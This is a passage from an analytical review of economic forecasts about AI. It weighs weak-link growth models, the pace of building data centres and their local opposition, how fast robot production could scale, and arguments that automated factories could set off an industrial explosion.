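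Information technology is a better precedent. Even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, when computing power was doubling every couple of years, it added at most about one percentage point a year to growth. Surveys in 2024 also found only small gains from generative AI, with time savings of 1.4 percent across the US workforce, but most people were then using chatbots that could do far less on their own than current AI agents.

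The model's numbers have even less support. Nobody has measured σ between physical and intelligence work, so Kording and Marinescu borrow the figure for capital and labour in US manufacturing. They also choose two of the model's weights to illustrate how wages could rise at first and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. The fall in wages is therefore possible in the model, but they don't present it as a prediction.

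### Needing a body and needing a person

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy by whether a task requires physical work, while Jones and Tonetti divide it by whether a machine can do the task. Spot-welding a car is physical work, but robots took it over long ago, so it is not a bottleneck in Jones and Tonetti's model. Negotiating a delicate business deal can happen entirely over video, so Kording and Marinescu's division puts it in the intelligence sector, but Jones and Tonetti list it among the tasks that people will probably keep for decades.

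The difference matters most if robots become capable. A general-purpose robot would remove many of Jones and Tonetti's weak links at once. In Kording and Marinescu's model, it would expand the physical sector, which the model assumes is fixed. They acknowledge this and suggest relabelling their sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" if robots replace people on a large scale. The relabelled model is much closer to Jones and Tonetti's, and it no longer gives a reason to think that physical work in particular will hold growth back.

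How long the two divisions stay close together depends on how much harder physical work is to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception are harder for computers than mathematics or logic. As a rough illustration, Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, supposes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones and that computing capacity grows by 22 percent a year. Machines then take over physical work about 80 years after office work. Amodei says the AI industry's capacity has been tripling every year, and at that rate the delay would be about 15 years.

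### Innovation aimed at the bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, so AI can't speed up AI research in particular. It also doesn't include digital workers that firms could add much faster than the population grows. These points apply mainly to office work, because even a million digital workers would do little for the patient with dementia unless some of them could do physical work.

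Coey also argues that people and machines often do a task jointly, whereas Jones and Tonetti assign each task to one or the other. A nurse with better monitoring equipment can look after more patients, so better machines may strengthen the weak links without automating them. In that case, 0.5 percent a year would be too low an estimate of how fast people improve.

His most damaging criticism is probably that Jones and Tonetti leave out inventors' incentives, which biases their model towards slow growth. Inventors work on what pays best, and when σ is below 1, income shifts to the bottleneck. In the economy where people keep 5 percent of tasks and everything else is free, all of GDP goes to that 5 percent, so anyone who could automate part of it would make a fortune. But high rewards don't guarantee quick results. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than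 20 years after the US defence agency DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Coey was responding to the January draft, and the computer-industry case in the March version partly addresses his criticism. He also concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

### One-off gains and fast growth

A ceiling on output doesn't rule out very fast growth on the way up to it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, an early review of the debate, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) noted that bottleneck arguments usually still allow a large one-off gain, which is fast growth if it happens within a few years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

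In the worked examples, whether growth is explosive depends on how quickly the gains arrive. A 14-fold increase in output over ten years is 30 percent a year, which counts as explosive even though σ is only 0.3 and people keep 5 percent of tasks forever. Over fifty years, the same increase is a little over 5 percent a year. Free office work could not produce explosive growth for a decade at a low σ. Even if every displaced worker found an equally productive job, a doubling of output over ten years would be about 7 percent a year. A decade of explosive growth therefore requires either a σ well above 0.5 or machines that take over most physical work as well.

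McCluskey predicts robots that match a typical person at general physical labour by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He accepts Jones and Tonetti's framework and thinks it would produce his forecast if they used his dates for automation. He also claims on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That goes too far, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy, for example, held back everything else, and he expects energy to be one of the next limits.

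He bases his dates on the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and he thinks this trend will carry over to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and an AI can get much better at those without any improvement in robots' hands. Jones and Tonetti's later dates come from data that end in 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could have had much effect. Neither source measures how soon machines will do physical work cheaply, which accounts for most of the difference between 2.5 percent and 30 percent growth.

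## Building data centres, factories and robots: how fast physical production can expand

Before machines can do physical work cheaply, somebody has to build them and the data centres that run their software. The data-centre boom gives an early indication of how fast that can happen, because the companies behind it have a lot of money and are in a hurry.

### Power, chips and construction time

The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 1 GW AI campus costs $41 billion, about two thirds of it for chips and other computing equipment. He expects US developers to complete 183 GW by 2032. Together with work on later projects, that would cost about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroads or electrification took.

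Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that US data centres' power demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, which is very fast for something that depends on buildings and power lines. It also forecasts that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time.

Electricity is the biggest obstacle to building data centres. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* estimates that proposed US projects totalling roughly 600 GW are still looking for power, while projects totalling 183 GW have signed agreements with utilities. The 600 GW figure overstates demand, because developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site. A model in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* suggests that the wait for power matters most to companies choosing a location.

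Building a data centre typically takes 18 to 24 months once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs research reported by the American Public Power Association. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that Colossus, a supercomputer that draws about 300 megawatts, took only 122 days. But Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will probably take four to five years. Fortune (2026) reported a shortage of electricians and power-line workers for the build-out. Chips remain a constraint too, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory-chip prices had risen as data-centre investment grew.

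Analysts disagree about how late data centre projects are running. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could face delays. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, thinks Sightline badly undercounted the sites under construction. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction in the US, but SemiAnalysis counts more than that for just two companies.

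Delays in 2027 look more certain. Developers plan to open about 37 GW that year, but by early August 2026 they had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it. With the median build time of 18 months, a project started that August would open in February 2028. The data firm SynMax therefore expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, still a large addition for one year. Shortages have so far delayed the build-out but have not stopped its growth.

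### Local consent

Voters could impose a firmer limit on building data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against the data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a Meta data centre.

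An exit poll found that 76 percent of voters would oppose a data centre in their own community. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the main concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution.

A state can block many data centre projects at once, while a town's vote only moves a project elsewhere. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the state passes new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the elections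 put 191 GW at new risk. Many of those projects would not have been built anyway, so the real loss should be smaller.

These limits come from rules, so building faster doesn't help unless it also gains people's support. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers have started to accept flexible arrangements and technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

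### The effect on GDP so far

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that all this building has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026 it exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards US GDP. Furman's estimate rises to 0.6 percent when he includes the accompanying stock market boom.

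His estimate comes from a single model, the Federal Reserve's, and covers only the extra demand, not any useful work the data centres do once they open. It is therefore a poor guide to how much AI could eventually raise output.

Furman's other figures suggest that some of the boom has replaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending on factories fell 22 percent after adjusting for costs. Furman expects higher interest rates to hold back other investment, much as Thiel did, though factory construction may have fallen for other reasons too. For AI to expand physical production as a whole, the economy will need more workers and machines, and robots could in principle serve as both.

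### How fast robot production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Makers of industrial robot arms, a mature product, took about eight years to double their output.

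New factories would cause the first delay. With unlimited money, a company could build one in 6 to 9 months in China, where Tesla began trial production in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

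Most components are plentiful, but precision gears called *reducers* are scarce. A reducer turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement that a joint needs. Suppliers make about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and each humanoid in the study uses six, so the world could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry got any reducers. That is still about 30 times the 2025 output. Suppliers can expand, since making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that chipmaking does, but robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

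Wartime production suggests how much a surge in demand can speed up manufacturing growth. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. If demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027, applying similar accelerations gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

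Denain and Rivière put more trust in their analysis of factories and gears, which gives lower numbers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million plausible if gear production expands aggressively. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production.

Billions of people do physical work. Replacing one billion of them would take 250 million robots if each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people. At a steady 3 million robots a year, that would take 83 years. If production instead doubled every year after 2030, manufacturers would have built 250 million by around the end of 2036, and starting from 1.5 million a year would delay this by only a year. The timeline therefore depends mostly on whether production can keep doubling. It might, because robots could help build more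 robots, but the study mostly leaves this out.

### The case for an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this feedback could develop in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. Former office workers would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these three effects gives a roughly tenfold gain.

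That seems too high. The best firms are productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two factors overlap, and advice can't give every firm the best equipment. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and materials to produce twice as much.

In the second stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. In 2022, US manufacturers' output, minus what they bought from other firms, was worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all of that output became new factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would reduce this to a year or less.

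Davidson and Hadshar also look at how quickly a robot could pay for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly calculates that a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in under six months. But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots would require new factories, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace paid human planners. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", which seems to better reflect how rough the method is.

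Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In the US economy as a whole, costs have tended to halve after about three doublings of production. If robots followed this pattern and started by doubling every year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. Eventually, in the third stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but nobody knows how to make a machine that does so and can also build a power station. The third stage is therefore much more speculative than the second.

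### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the one-year figure a firmer basis (Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). He uses the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. His calculation has four steps:

1. For each industry, find the materials and energy it uses to make a dollar of output, the buildings and equipment it needs, and how fast they wear out.
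2. Replace every worker with robots and computing, which become two more products for the economy to make.
3. Put everything left after running costs and repairs into new capacity, and nothing into extra consumer goods.
4. Find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate without any running short. This gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

With a single industry, the calculation reduces to a simple formula:

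doubling time in years ≈ 0.69 ÷ (share reinvested × annual surplus ÷ capital)

Suppose $100 of capital produces a surplus of $80 a year after materials, energy and repairs. If the owners reinvest all of it and new machines start work immediately, capital doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.8 years, or about ten months. If they reinvest half, doubling takes twice as long, about 21 months. Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output is 20 months.

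Today's economy can't grow just by building more factories, because a new factory is useless without people to work in it. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Once factories can make the robots that work in them, it becomes worth building as many factories as possible. This requires no inventions beyond the AI and robots.

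Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, gives a doubling time of about 10.5 months if factories run much longer hours than now. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy raises this to 1.2 years. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

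The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder suggests in his article. In the technical version, a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two at today's operating hours, but in the article he writes that it would not affect growth significantly. However, he thinks a robot economy would abandon methods designed around human workers, which *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

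### Why the first doubling would take years

An economy in which robots can do everything would still start with today's factories. The US produces a lot of consumer goods and services, but too few machine tools and too little metal for rapid expansion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder works out the fastest way to change this mix without letting living standards fall.

Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, since it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If the economy reinvests half its output and construction adds a half-year delay, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. By then the economy mostly makes what it needs for growth, so later doublings are faster.

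The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, devoting 13 percent of GDP to automated production doubles the economy in about five years. Devoting 0.1 percent still doubles it in about twelve years, because the automated factories soon pay for most of their own expansion.

This timetable's main weakness is that Binder models a planner who always chooses the best investments. Real investors misjudge demand, and projects run late. Even before the recent delays, only about 72 percent of US data centres due within a year opened on time. Binder also compares his robot numbers with Epoch AI's and finds them broadly consistent, but his model passes 20 million robots around year four. That fits the top of the range Denain and Rivière call plausible and is well above what their "clearly achievable" rate would produce. The first doubling could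 easily take longer than five years.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Both forecasts assume AI that can do nearly all physical work, which no current robot can come close to doing. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. This is a reasonable argument that AI could control the machines, but it doesn't show that robots will be reliable or cheap enough for every job on a building site.

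He also argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. By then, he thinks, AI will probably have learned to do the remaining tasks too. Over ten years, even this limited expansion would mean growth of about 35 percent a year.

Binder's arithmetic works if he means one in 20 of the tasks people do now. If he means one in 20 of all tasks, including those machines already do, Jones and Tonetti's estimate allows only about a fourfold increase. Retraining would also take time, and the US already has too few electricians for its data centres. Bara shows that if one essential physical task can never be automated at any cost, people remain a limit in the long run. Binder's reply therefore makes a long period of rapid growth plausible, but rapid growth can continue after that only if AI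 eventually takes over the remaining tasks.

Advanced chips could be another bottleneck because, as a commenter on Part 1 pointed out, making them is very complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital needed in the economy he describes, but admitted that he hadn't looked at them in detail. Chips could still limit growth even if that share is small, just as reducers are a small part of a robot but limit how many robots can be built.

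### Permits and politics

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts for assuming constant returns to capital, meaning that output rises in proportion to capital. Binder has a good reason to assume this, since in his model the number of workers doubles along with the number of machines. But an economy can't manufacture land or public consent, so if suitable sites become scarce, doubling the machines will less than double output.

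Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment, but he doubts it could stop it because he thinks some government would eventually allow the robots. Factories can move out of a state that bans them, and a country that bans them may see a rival gain a much larger industrial base.

The November votes weaken the early part of this argument. Opposition appeared in many places at once, and a developer who loses a site may wait years for power at the next one. An industrial explosion would also need many more mines, power stations and factories, and people may like these even less than data centres. Still, Binder's argument requires only one large country to permit the expansion, and the military advantage would give that country a strong reason to do so. His argument is more convincing about whether the expansion would eventually happen than about how soon.

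### Physical output and GDP

Part of the gap between Binder and the economists comes from what they measure. He forecasts physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP. As goods become plentiful, their prices fall, so further increases in output add less to GDP.

If physical goods account for 20 percent of spending and σ is 0.5, then by the weak-link formula, making those goods unlimited would raise GDP by only 25 percent, all else equal. Factories could double their output every year while GDP grew slowly, because people would spend most of their income on care, teaching and other services that still needed a person. But robots would also cook, clean and drive, so the gain would probably be larger.

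Binder's robots would expand the physical capital that Kording and Marinescu hold fixed. Jones and Tonetti also let machines take over physical work, so they and Binder disagree mostly about how soon that will happen. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. He is mostly right, but his input-output tables can't show when full automation will happen either.
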